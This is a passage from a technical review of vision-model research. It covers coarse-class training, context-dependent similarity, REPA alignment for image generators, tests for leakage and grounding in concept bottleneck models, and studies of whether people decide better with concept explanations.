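The classes are based on the principal components (the directions of greatest variation) of a trained network's representations of all the ImageNet photographs. Splitting the photographs at the median of the first component gives two classes. Splitting them at the median of the second gives four, and a third split gives eight. An image that is above the median on the first component, below it on the second and above it on the third belongs to the class (+, −, +). With eight classes, each label carries three bits of information, compared with about ten for a choice among 1,000 categories.

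A small network trained on eight such classes, derived from CLIP, matched human similarities on THINGS better than the same network trained on the usual 1,000. It also beat every pretrained model in the comparison, including CLIP. The advantage over the 1,000-class network held for 82% of the objects, and larger, more modern architectures showed the same pattern. Networks trained on coarse classes with 10,000 photographs, about 1% of ImageNet, also beat the 1,000-class network trained on all of ImageNet.

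The classes have to be sensible. When Mehta and Bonner derived them from raw pixels, the classes mostly reflected brightness and contrast, and the trained networks matched recordings from the visual cortex worse than an untrained network did. Classes written by hand worked. The researchers combined three distinctions: natural or artificial, small or large, and indoor or outdoor. The resulting network did better on human similarity than one trained on 1,000 classes, but slightly worse than the one trained on CLIP-derived classes.

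This changes the estimate of how much human data is necessary. The handmade version needed 3,000 either-or answers, three for each ImageNet category, which a language model gave and a person checked. Nobody had to compare pictures, though people still contributed the labels that sort ImageNet's photographs into categories and the captions that CLIP learned from.

The test may also favour the network trained on eight classes. Three objects drawn at random from 1,854 kinds usually differ in obvious ways, so a model can score well by separating animals, food and vehicles. The object-by-object comparison has a similar weakness, because it measures an object's similarity to all the others, most of which are very different from it. Training a network on eight classes does little to teach it how a poodle differs from a Dalmatian. Mehta and Bonner accept that fine recognition needs further learning,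 and propose teaching the broad classes first and the narrow ones afterwards. AligNet has the advantage in fine recognition, since it starts from models that can already tell breeds apart. The two studies use different measures on THINGS, so their scores don't show which method comes closer to people.

### Similarity that changes with context

AligNet gives every image one fixed position, so two images are equally similar whatever else is in view. People don't work like this, and Muttenthaler and colleagues list it among their method's limitations. Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, let a further image c change the similarity of images i and j:

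s(i, j | c) = x_iᵀ A_c x_j

Here x_i and x_j are representations scaled to length 1, and A_c is a matrix that a small network computes from the context image. If A_c is the identity matrix, the formula gives ordinary cosine similarity. Otherwise, A_c stretches some directions and shrinks others.

In their example, the three images are a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. Suppose the representations have one number for "animal" and one for "vehicle", with the dog at (1, 0), the canoe at (0, 1) and the cart at (0.6, 0.8). Without context, the cart is closer to the canoe (0.8) than to the dog (0.6), so the dog is the odd one out. With a picture of a deer as context, suppose A_c multiplies the animal direction by 1.5 and the vehicle direction by 0.5. The cart's similarity to the dog rises to 0.9 and its similarity to the canoe falls to 0.4, so the canoe becomes the odd one out, which is also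 the choice people made.

Context improved accuracy by up to 15% over a version of the model without it. It helped all three types of vision model tested, including the versions already fine-tuned with AligNet.

Some of that gain may come from how the researchers built the task. People in the original study saw eight pictures around a central one and chose the two most similar to it. Born and colleagues turned each answer into six odd-one-out triplets, each made of the two chosen pictures and one of the six rejected ones, with the central picture as context. A model that isn't given the central picture is missing what people compared the others with, so it was bound to do worse.

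If similarity depends on context, no single table of similarities can be complete, however many people contribute to it. Context-sensitive models need human choices made in many different contexts. The coarse-class result suggests that a few broad distinctions can be enough to get the overall layout right, but predicting what people will say in a particular situation takes much more data.

### Image generators that copy an encoder

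Image generators are trained to copy an encoder's features to speed up training and improve the pictures, not to make the generators more like people. *Representation Alignment for Generation* (Yu, Kwak and colleagues, 2024) introduced the standard method, called representation alignment or REPA.

Developers train a diffusion transformer by mixing a compressed image z₀ with random noise z₁:

z_t = (1 − t) z₀ + t z₁

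At t = 0.5, the mixture is half image and half noise. The network takes z_t as input and predicts the direction from image to noise, z₁ − z₀. To make a new image, it starts from pure noise and follows its predictions backwards. During training, it develops internal features that resemble those of image encoders, but *Representation Conditioning for Generation* (2026) notes that it learns semantic features slowly if this prediction is its only task.

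REPA gives it a second task. A frozen encoder, usually DINOv2, looks at the clean image and produces a list of numbers y_n for each patch n. The generator sees only the noisy version and has to predict those numbers from one of its own early layers, h:

L = L_denoising − λ · (1/N) Σ cos(y_n, g(h_n))

N is the number of patches (256 for the images in the study), and g is a small network that translates between the two representations. With λ = 0.5, raising the average cosine from 0.2 to 0.8 lowers the loss by 0.3. Developers discard g and the encoder after training, so they add no computation when the finished generator runs.

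Yu and colleagues measured image quality by FID, a distance between the statistics of generated and real images, where lower is better. Their largest SiT generator scored 8.3 after 7 million training steps. With REPA, it reached 7.9 after 400,000 steps, which is the source of the widely quoted 17.5-fold speed-up, and 5.9 after 4 million. A DiT generator with REPA needed 850,000 steps to match the result it reached without REPA in 7 million, a speed-up of about eight. These ratios count only the generator's training steps and leave out the computation used to train DINOv2, which also learned from a larger collection of images than the generator's training set.

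### What "semantic" means for a generator

Yu and colleagues describe REPA as closing a "semantic gap" between the generator's features and DINOv2's. They mean that a linear probe recognises ImageNet categories less accurately from the generator's features than from DINOv2's, which differs from the term's meaning in older work on image search. "Semantic" features here are therefore features that are useful for recognising human categories, whether or not anyone can name them. The method uses no human similarity judgements.

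The paper argues that encoders with more semantic features make better teachers. The table shows some of the evidence, from a medium-sized SiT trained for 400,000 steps. Probe accuracy is measured on the generator's own aligned layer.

| Encoder to copy | FID (lower is better) | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | – |
| MAE-L | 12.5 | 57.3% |
| MoCov3-L | 11.9 | 63.0% |
| CLIP-L | 11.0 | 67.2% |
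| SigLIP-L | 10.2 | 68.8% |
| DINOv2-L | 10.0 | 68.1% |
| DINOv2-B | 9.7 | 65.7% |

The general trend fits the argument, but the details fit less well. Even the weakest encoder gives about two thirds of the total improvement, and the generator with the best probe accuracy doesn't make the best pictures. Moving the alignment from layer 8 to layer 16 raised probe accuracy from 68.1% to 71.1% but made the pictures worse, with FID rising from 10.0 to 12.1. Yu and colleagues suspect that the later layers produce fine detail better when they aren't aligned, which would explain this result without contradicting the main argument.

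*What matters for Representation Alignment* proposes a different explanation. Across 27 encoders, it finds that picture quality is predicted by spatial structure, meaning how similar the patches of one image are to one another. In a photograph of a frog on a lily pad, an encoder with good spatial structure gives the frog's patches features that are similar to one another and different from the leaf's, whether or not a probe could recover the label "frog" from them. The paper's improved method, iREPA, makes two small changes to preserve this structure. It replaces the translating network g with a convolution, which processes neighbouring patches together, and adds a normalisation step that increases the contrast between patches.

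REPA compares each patch with its counterpart separately, so it doesn't directly check whether the relations between patches are right. *Beyond Point-Wise Matching* (2026) proposes matching those relations instead. This makes it similar to AligNet, which also copies relations and ignores absolute positions, but AligNet compares whole images rather than patches.

If this account is right, generators learn more from their teachers about which parts of a picture belong together than about what those parts are. "Semantic" is then too strong a word, at least for the part of the teacher's knowledge that improves the pictures.

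Alignment appears to change how a generator's features are organised. In *REPA-G*, the features of an unaligned SiT did not form semantic groups, while those of an aligned SiT were orderly enough for users to steer the output with them during generation.

*Revisiting Spectral Representations in Generative Diffusion Models* (2026) lists other successors, with versions for video and for older network designs, and HASTE, which ends the alignment partway through training. REPA-E also uses the alignment loss to train the component that compresses the images. According to the survey *Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model* (2026), the ordinary denoising loss can't train this component because it makes the compressed images too smooth. *Representation-driven Endoscopic Visual Embedding Alignment for Latent Generation* (Caetano et al., 2026) builds on iREPA but replaces the general-purpose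 teacher with encoders adapted to endoscopy.

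## Testing whether a feature means what its name says

A feature's name matters more in a concept bottleneck than in an image generator, which can benefit from its teacher's features even if nobody can say what they mean. A radiologist using a concept bottleneck will read a high "bone spur" score as a sign of bone spurs. The score can mislead her through *leakage*, if it also carries information unrelated to bone spurs. It can also lack *grounding*, if it responds to something other than the part of the x-ray where she would look for them. A score can have both problems and still predict bone spurs accurately, so detecting these problems requires tests other than accuracy.

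### How an accurate score can leak

Suppose a model has a score for "yellow beak" and its photographs show four species in equal numbers. The scores here are invented.

| Species | Yellow beak? | Score | Rounded score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackbird | Yes | 0.9 | 1 |
| Starling | Yes | 0.6 | 1 |
| Jackdaw | No | 0.4 | 0 |
| Crow | No | 0.1 | 0 |

With a cutoff of 0.5, the score classifies every beak correctly. But each species has a different score, so the final classifier can identify the species from this score alone. The true label narrows four species down to two, which is 1 bit of information. The score narrows them down to one, which is 2 bits, and the extra bit is leakage.

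This also makes corrections risky. A person who sees a starling's yellow beak might correctly raise the "yellow beak" score from 0.6 to 1, but the higher score may make the final classifier more likely to predict "blackbird".

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, give the condition for a score without leakage:

I(Z; X | C) = 0

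Here Z is the score, X the image, C the concept's true label and I mutual information. Once you know whether the beak is yellow, the score should give no further information about the photograph. In the table it gives 1 more bit, because it still separates blackbirds from starlings. Ordinary concept training doesn't enforce this condition, because it only rewards scores that predict the label, and a score that encoded the whole image could do that too.

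Their *minimal* concept bottleneck model adds a penalty for anything in a score that the label can't predict. For yes-or-no concepts, and leaving out constant factors, training minimises

L_Y + β Σ L_C + γ Σ (z_j − t_j)²

L_Y and L_C are the usual task and concept losses, and β and γ are weights. The last term compares z_j, the model's value for concept j, with a target t_j that depends only on the label. The target is 3 for "present" and −3 for "absent". If a sigmoid produced the scores in the table, the blackbird's value would be about 2.2 and the starling's about 0.4. Their penalties would be about 0.6 and 6.7, so training would pull both towards 3. The model also adds random noise to each value, which obscures small remaining differences. A person who corrects a concept can enter 3 or −3 and doesn't need Koh and colleagues' percentile rule.

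To test this, the researchers left some known properties off the concept list. They then measured how much of the uncertainty about those properties the model's representation removed, beyond what the true concept labels already removed. The table compares a standard bottleneck with the strictest minimal one.

| Dataset | Leakage, standard | Leakage, minimal | Task accuracy, standard | Task accuracy, minimal |
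|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (objects on a robot arm) | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D (simple objects) | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB (birds) | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

On the first two datasets, the penalty removed all the leakage the researchers could measure. Accuracy fell sharply, as it should, because the listed concepts predict the answer poorly there and the model could no longer use leaked information to make up for them. On the other three datasets, even the strictest setting removed little of it. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that highly varied images remain difficult. The low figures for birds may only mean that the listed concepts already identify most species, so there is little other information to leak.

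Concept accuracy would not have revealed any of this. On the three datasets where it was below 100%, the two models differed by at most half a percentage point.

### Two measures of leakage

The condition is hard to check directly, because X is an entire image. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure two narrower quantities. The *concepts-task leakage* score (CTL) is the extra information that a concept's score carries about the answer Y:

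CTL = max(0, [I(Z; Y) − I(C; Y)] / H(Y))

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the answer before anyone looks at the concept. For "yellow beak" in the table, H(Y) is 2 bits, so the CTL is (2 − 1) / 2 = 0.5.

The *interconcept leakage* score (ICL) asks whether two scores reveal more about each other than their true labels do:

ICL = max(0, I(Z₁; Z₂) / √(H(Z₁) H(Z₂)) − I(C₁; C₂) / √(H(C₁) H(C₂)))

Suppose a second concept, "patterned plumage", applies to the starling and the jackdaw. Its label is unrelated to the "yellow beak" label, since each combination of the two labels occurs once. If its score also had a different value for each species, either score could be worked out from the other, and the ICL would be 1.

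The researchers average both measures over all concepts. They tested the measures on models that should not leak, because the final classifier is trained on true labels and every score is rounded. Both measures were close to zero for these models, but an older measure was not.

The new measures also detect differences that accuracy misses. Two models of simple three-dimensional shapes both got every concept and answer right. When the researchers replaced the predicted scores with the true labels, one model stayed perfect, while the other's accuracy fell by 67 percentage points. Across eight sets of models, the correlation between the CTL and this drop in accuracy ranged from 0.49 to 0.84, compared with −0.06 to 0.82 for the older measure.

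Parisini and colleagues used the measures to find what causes leakage. Weak concept training was one cause, but strengthening it never removed leakage completely, and strengthening it too much sometimes made leakage worse. Removing concepts that the task needs increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons. Using a final classifier too simple for the task increased leakage in 7 of 9, because the model stored the missing calculations in the concept scores.

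Both measures need true concept labels, and both evaluate only one score or one pair at a time, so they can miss information that is spread over many scores. They also count every detail beyond the yes-or-no label as leakage. If starlings have duller beaks than blackbirds, a score of 0.6 could accurately describe the beak, but the CTL would still be 0.5. Concept embedding models required simpler versions of the measures, without the subtraction, because estimates for long vectors and for single labels aren't comparable.

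Leakage measures are hard to validate on real data because the true amount of leakage is unknown. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) builds artificial data in which the answer depends on the concepts and on a separate leakage term. The experimenter sets how much information that term contains and can then check whether a measure rises and falls with that amount.

### Random words and random directions

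An easier control is to make the concepts meaningless and see whether accuracy drops. De Santis and colleagues put "bird" in front of random dictionary words, giving names like "bird pizza", so that the labelling model would still find the "concept" in some pictures. They then repeated the labelling and training.

In the bottleneck labelled by an object detector, one or two random concepts were sometimes enough for a correct prediction, because the detector had looked for each concept only in images of the classes that concept was assigned to. If "bird pizza" was listed for just one species, only photographs of that species could be labelled positive for it, so a positive label identified the species. Running the detector for every concept on every image removes this particular leak.

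Schmalwasser and colleagues removed the names and computed the concept scores with random weights. On CIFAR-100, bottlenecks built from the usual concept lists were about as accurate as bottlenecks built from the same number of random scores.

Random scores work because a classifier can undo the way they mix a representation's numbers. If a representation has two numbers, a and b, two random scores might be 0.5a + 2b and 3a − b. Anyone who knows both scores can solve for a and b, and a trained classifier can learn to do the equivalent. In a longer representation, many of the numbers vary together, so the classifier may need fewer random scores than there are numbers.

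Their remedy is to stop the final classifier from adapting. They used artificial pictures of single objects, each belonging to one of 36 classes determined by its shape, colour and texture. For each bottleneck, they compared the usual trained classifier with a fixed rule that maps the true concepts to the correct class.

| Source of concept labels | Concept accuracy | Task accuracy, trained classifier | Task accuracy, fixed rule |
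|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, same kind of picture | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels, 25% flipped at random | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| True labels, different-looking pictures | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| DINOv3 (image encoder) | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO (object detector) | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The fixed rule exposes most of the problems, all of which the trained classifier hides. The object detector rarely detected the concepts that were present, yet its concept accuracy was 85%, because most concepts are absent from any one picture and a model can score well by nearly always answering "absent". With the fixed rule, it did barely better than the 3% expected from guessing.

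Real tasks seldom come with such a rule. A practitioner who has some true concept labels can train the final classifier on them and then feed it the predicted scores, as in Koh and colleagues' independent training. A practitioner without labels can still use the earlier warning sign, which is how easily a simple classifier tells the concept images from the task images. That ease correlated at more than 0.9 with the errors that the mismatch caused.

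### Where accuracy on bird photographs comes from

All these tests use the concept labels as ground truth. CUB's voted labels are the same for every photograph of a species, so a model could recognise the species first and then infer its concepts from the species. Its scores would match the labels exactly and satisfy I(Z; X | C) = 0, even if the beak had no influence on the "hooked beak" score.

*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* reports that the standard bottleneck and the concept embedding model both score about 95% against the voted labels. A model that reported exactly what the annotators saw in each photograph would score only about 82%, because the two kinds of label don't always match. This suggests that both models predict what is typical of a species, whether or not the photograph shows it.

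Some of the mismatch may come from annotators' careless mistakes, which the vote corrected. But when the researchers kept only the labels annotators had marked as definite, agreement rose to only 84%.

The researchers then trained classifiers to name the species from each photograph's true labels, without the image. The best one got 37.5% right, while bottleneck models commonly report more than 70%. The extra accuracy needs an explanation, although 37.5% isn't an upper limit, since the labels are noisy and an image shows shades of colour that a yes-or-no label loses.

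Models may use information outside the scores they display. To test this, the researchers trained linear probes to predict the species from the displayed scores alone, and again after rounding them.

| Model | Training labels | Model's own accuracy | Probe on scores | Probe on rounded scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard bottleneck | Voted | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% |
| Concept embedding model | Voted | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% |
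| Standard bottleneck | Per photograph | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% |
| Concept embedding model | Per photograph | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% |

With per-photograph labels, a probe that uses only the concept embedding model's scores is 15 points less accurate than the model. A probe on the model's internal vectors recovers the full accuracy, so the vectors contain the information missing from the scores. Rounding the scores lowers the probe's accuracy by another 13 points because it removes information in the exact values, such as the difference between 0.9 and 0.6. The standard bottleneck has smaller gaps between the model and the probe, which may only reflect differences in training.

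With voted labels, rounding barely reduces accuracy, because a rounded list of 112 concepts can still identify the species. So although some researchers recommend rounding to prevent leakage, it can't stop a model from inferring concepts from the species.

The next experiment tested how species information gets into the scores. The researchers trained models only on the voted concept labels and limited how much of the image could influence each score. The images were 224 pixels wide, and each concept's score came from the patch that matched it best.

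| Image area behind each score | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy of a probe on the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% |

Most of the species information seems to come from outside a small patch. When the researchers also trained the 33-pixel model to predict the species, probe accuracy rose from 43% to 55%, but concept accuracy fell from 90% to 71%. Joint training therefore made the scores match their concepts less well, which Koh and colleagues' design allows.

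Leakage explains only part of the drop from 72% to 43%. Small patches also exclude legitimate evidence, such as body shape or wing pattern, and the patch-based network may differ from the ordinary one in other ways. The paper notes that 43% is close to the 37.5% from true labels. But that comparison mixes two kinds of label, and the same patch-based model trained on per-photograph labels reached only 25%.

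The length of the representation may be another source. A concept score is usually a dot product,

w · h = ‖w‖ ‖h‖ cos θ

where h is the image's representation, w the concept's weights and θ the angle between them. A longer h makes every score more extreme, regardless of which concepts the image shows. In one standard model, the lengths of w and h accounted for 99.7% of the variation in scores. Fixing both at 1 left concept accuracy almost unchanged, at 82% instead of 83%, but species accuracy fell from 40% to 3%. The restriction may also have made the task harder to learn, so the size of that fall is only a rough guide.

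### Whether scores respond to the right part of the image

In the patch-based model, one can trace each score to the patch that produced it. CUB also records where each bird's beak, wings and other parts are. The researchers counted how often the patch that produced a concept's score lay within about 34 pixels of the part named in the concept.

| Part named in the concept | Trained on voted labels | Trained on per-photograph labels |
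|---|---|---|
| Head or beak | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

With voted labels, the model often based its scores for the wings, body and tail on the head, which is the most useful part for telling species apart. This happened less often with labels for individual photographs, although tails and legs remained difficult. So restricting scores to small patches doesn't guarantee that they come from the body part they name, and the choice of labels also matters.

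Hiding part of the image is a test that works for any model. The researchers blurred the part a concept refers to, and compared the effect with that of blurring a random area or an unrelated part. In the concept embedding model, blurring the right part lowered the concept's score by an average of 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, only 0.017 more than blurring a random area and 0.003 more than blurring an unrelated part. Yet the predicted species changed in 19% of cases, and a person reading the scores would have seen almost no reason for the change.

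Blurring the part that a concept names lowered the patch-based model's scores, which run from −1 to 1, by 0.437 on average, 0.355 more than blurring a random area did. However, most of this drop came from the head. Blurring the head lowered the scores of head concepts by 0.755, while blurring other parts lowered the scores of their concepts by only 0.135.

Other datasets and models may behave differently, but label-free models have shown a result similar to the concept embedding one. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* reports that Jeon and colleagues deleted the relevant part of the image and found that scores in these models kept 87% to 90% of their value.

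A score can be unresponsive even when training has worked. Voted labels don't depend on whether a part is visible, so a model that gives "hooked beak" a high score when the beak is hidden is predicting what it was trained to predict. The researchers also didn't correct any scores, so they haven't shown how much poor grounding harms someone who does correct them. The location test covers only concepts that the model correctly detected, so it leaves out false alarms.

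### When leakage may be worth accepting

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that trying to remove all leakage is a mistake. Nearly every real list of concepts is incomplete, so a model restricted to those concepts loses accuracy. Avoiding that loss requires the missing information to reach the answer some other way.

Leakage is called *benign* if it meets two conditions. This definition assumes that each concept's representation divides into a part C̄, which changes when a person corrects the concept, and a remainder R.

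- *Sufficiency*: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). The remainders contain everything in the image that helps predict the answer and that the true concepts leave out.
- *Localisation*: I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ). Given everything else in the bottleneck, the part that a person can correct adds as much about the answer as the true concept adds to the other true concepts. (Ĉ₋ᵢ and C₋ᵢ are the representations and labels of the other concepts.)

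The side channel in the earlier blackbird example breaks the second condition, because it carried its own evidence about the beak.

To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss to training, the average of

L_Y(f(g(x | C := c)), y)

This is the ordinary task loss, computed after replacing every concept with its true label. If the model already receives the true value of "yellow beak", it gains nothing by storing a second copy in the remainder, and can use that space for what the concepts miss. He proves that this loss promotes sufficiency if localisation already holds. His case for localisation is weaker, because it rests on the tendency of neural networks to learn simple solutions, supported by experiments.

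The main experiment kept only 22 of CUB's 112 concepts and gave one model 500 extra unnamed units. With the new loss, this model identified 73.3% of species correctly, against 47.6% for a leak-free bottleneck model, and predicted the concepts almost as well. The experiment also compared the five units with the largest weights in the final classifier for each species. On average, the two models shared 4.3 of the five. Two training runs of the leak-free model shared 4.5, while a leaky model trained without the new loss shared only 2.0 with the leak-free model.

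These results show that a model can use its concepts despite leakage, but not that people can understand its decisions. About 26 points of accuracy depend on units that nobody can inspect. The five largest weights don't show how much the many smaller ones add up to. A model would also predict concepts well on CUB if it simply looked them up by species. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage can help a model learn shortcuts, but treats shortcuts as a problem of neural networks in general.

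Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from concepts describing a biopsy, such as how aggressive the tumour looks. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't one of the concepts. The model may learn to encode signs of spread in the aggressiveness score, and a doctor who corrects that score would then change the recommendation for the wrong reason.

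Benign leakage would keep those signs out of the part the doctor corrects, but she still wouldn't know that they had influenced the recommendation. Parisini and colleagues conclude that if nobody can supply the missing concepts, the task doesn't suit this kind of model. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a leak-free model explains no more and is less accurate. His argument is convincing when a partial explanation is enough, but not when the doctor has to account for everything behind the decision.

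### Which tests to run, in order

It makes sense to start with the labels, because faulty labels can distort most of the later results.

| Order | Test | Failure it detects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Compare the concept labels with what individual images show | Labels that describe the class instead of the image |
| 2 | Train a classifier on the true concept labels alone | A list that lacks concepts the task needs |
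| 3 | Replace the concept names with random words, then repeat the labelling and training | Accuracy that doesn't depend on the concepts, or labels that give away the answer |
| 4 | Predict the answer from the displayed scores alone, then from rounded scores | Information that bypasses the scores or hides in their exact values |
| 5 | Calculate CTL and ICL for each concept | Particular scores that carry extra information about the answer or other concepts |
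| 6 | Feed the predicted scores to a fixed rule, or to a classifier trained on true labels | Wrong concept scores that a trained classifier has learned to work around |
| 7 | Blur the relevant part of the image, then an unrelated part and a random area | Scores that don't respond to the evidence a person would check |

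## Testing whether people can use the features

A concept score can pass all of these tests and still not help the radiologist who reads it. To benefit, she has to understand the concept, notice when its score is wrong, and make a better diagnosis than she would without it. Most researchers simulate the radiologist instead of testing real ones. For example, *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (2026) replaced every wrong concept prediction in a cancer-imaging model with the true label. This raised the AUC, a measure of how well the model ranks cases (1 is perfect), by 0.011 for masses, 0.034 for calcifications and 0.139 for lung nodules. But this simulation assumes that someone already knows which predictions are wrong. *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (2026) leaves a formal evaluation by radiologists to future work.

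### Whether people recognise a feature

Guide Labs asked people to name the concepts behind lists of words. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) gave people a similar task, using features that sparse autoencoders found in six image encoders. They used one photograph for each of 559 broad categories. For each photograph, they chose the three features that mattered most to each model's prediction.

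For each feature, participants saw a synthetic image and nine photographs that activate it strongly, with heatmaps showing where it is active. Some then clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected the feature to be active. Others described the feature in a few words and rated their confidence. The analysis covers 377 people.

A click's score depends on its percentile p in the new photograph's heatmap. If p_μ is the percentile of the average activation, a click above it scores

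50 + 50 · (p − p_μ) / (1 − p_μ)

With p_μ at 0.6, a click at 0.9 scores 87.5 and a click at the average scores 50, so a feature that is active almost everywhere gets no advantage. The "plausibility" of the descriptions is their similarity, measured with CLIP, to the image regions that activate the feature most, and "agreement" is how similar different people's descriptions are.

| Model | Clicks (chance: 50) | Plausibility (chance: 0.19) | Agreement | Confidence (1 to 5) |
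|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B (category labels) | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S (same, smaller) | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

The two plain classifiers did best. The choice of features may have favoured them, because it depended on recognising ImageNet's categories and these models were trained on category labels. People were most confident about DINOv2's features, but they located these least accurately and described them least consistently, so asking people whether they understand a feature is a poor test of whether they do.

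Colin and colleagues conclude that a model's capability is unrelated to how recognisable its features are. Recognisability had a correlation with ImageNet accuracy of −0.48 for clicks and −0.60 for plausibility, and neither was significant. But with only six models, a correlation would have to be stronger than about ±0.8 to be significant. Plausibility had a correlation of −0.77 with image segmentation accuracy, so the study can't rule out a trade-off between capability and recognisability. It does show that better models don't automatically have more recognisable features.

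Two other properties did correlate with how recognisable features were. Locality, meaning that a feature is active in a small part of the image, had a correlation of 0.91 with clicks and 0.99 with plausibility. Agreement with human similarity judgements on THINGS had a correlation of about 0.85 with all three measures. Agreement on the broad comparisons in the Levels dataset also correlated positively, but not significantly, and agreement on fine-grained similarity showed no clear relationship. Colin and colleagues suggest training on odd-one-out choices to make features more recognisable, but they didn't test an AligNet model.

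### Whether people decide better with concepts

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of concept bottleneck models as decision aids, made up of two studies. In one, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, 342 people had to tell two species of sparrow apart. Each person judged ten items, and the model was wrong on two of them. The model used six concepts, such as "time pressure" for emails and "striped chest" for birds.

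The researchers assigned people to four kinds of help. The odds ratio is the odds of a correct answer for people with help divided by the odds for people without it, adjusted for differences between people and items.

| Help | Emails: accuracy | Emails: odds ratio | Birds: accuracy | Birds: odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 1 | 73% | 1 |
| Model's answer | 81% | 1.44 | 79% | 1.42 |
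| Answer and concepts | 83% | 1.75 | 82% | 1.85 |
| Answer and concepts they could change | 83% | 1.65 | 83% | 1.98 |

People did better with every kind of help than with none, except that seeing only the model's answer made no significant difference for birds. But neither version with concepts was significantly better than the answer alone in either study. The model by itself was right on 80% of the items, and the best groups beat it by only about three points.

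Concepts helped most clearly when the model misjudged an email. People who saw fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the model's answer (p = 0.047). For birds the model got wrong, there was no significant difference.

About a third of the people who could change concepts never did. The rest mostly changed concepts that were wrong. In the bird study, people changed 33% of wrong concepts and 5% of correct ones. Accuracy on birds was 88% when they changed something and 79% when they didn't. On emails, it was about the same either way (82% and 83%).

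Leaving out the people who never changed anything raises accuracy on birds to 86%, significantly better than the bare answer (p = 0.049). This comparison is no longer randomized, so the people who remain may have tried harder. Bogani and colleagues doubt that extra effort explains the whole gain, since the same exclusion made no comparable difference for emails. Yet the odds ratio relative to unaided people rose in both studies, from 1.65 to 2.04 for emails and from 1.98 to 2.69 for birds.

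They recommend these models for difficult tasks with concepts that are easy to see. Two annotators agreed on 90% of the bird concepts but only 74% of the email ones, which fits that advice. The two tasks also differed in familiarity, so the studies can't separate the two explanations.

The bird study also shows that simulated corrections can overstate the benefit. The final classifier identified all 59 test birds correctly when given the dataset's own concept labels, so a simulated expert would have reached 100%. Real people with the same controls reached 83%.

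*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier pair of studies with similar results, in which 104 people played Blackjack with a model's advice. With an accurate model, players who saw its concepts chose the right move 91.0% of the time, compared with 84.6% for those who saw only its suggestion. Across both models tested, seeing the concepts helped significantly, but correcting them did not help significantly more.

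Their other study asked 12 doctors with expertise in dermatology to diagnose ten skin images each. The seven who changed concepts were right 78.6% of the time and the other five 78.0%. Only 14 of the 93 changes altered the model's diagnosis. The changes mostly left the concepts at least as accurate as before, but the model's diagnoses generally didn't improve.

When the doctors did not change the concepts, they agreed with the model 82% of the time, although it was right on only 70% of the images. When they did change concepts, they had agreed with the model's first answer 66% of the time. Furby and colleagues think that corrections helped doctors judge how far to trust the model. Doctors may instead have changed concepts because they already disagreed with it.

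### Other evidence from medicine

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) reports the clearest positive result in medicine. Seventy-six dermatologists diagnosed 16 images each, first with only a model's answer and later with the visual signs it had detected and their locations as well. Their accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7% (p = 0.013), which is less than half an extra correct diagnosis per doctor. Thirty-four improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. The gain was not significant in the subgroup of 25 who used a dedicated eye tracker.

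The doctors always saw the explanations second, on the same images, so some of the gain could come from seeing each image again. The researchers think this unlikely, because doctors remember medical images poorly. The network predicts the diagnosis and the visual signs through separate outputs, so the signs may have helped the doctors without being the reason for its diagnosis.

The group's previous study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024), found that explanations increased confidence and trust but did not significantly improve accuracy compared with the model's answer alone. That study showed every explanation, including low-confidence ones, while the later study showed only those with the highest confidence.

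It is also unclear which clinicians benefit most. The 2024 study found larger gains for dermatologists with more experience of dermoscopy (examining skin under magnification), but the 2025 study found no link with years of experience. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites work by Gaube and colleagues in which less experienced clinicians gained most.

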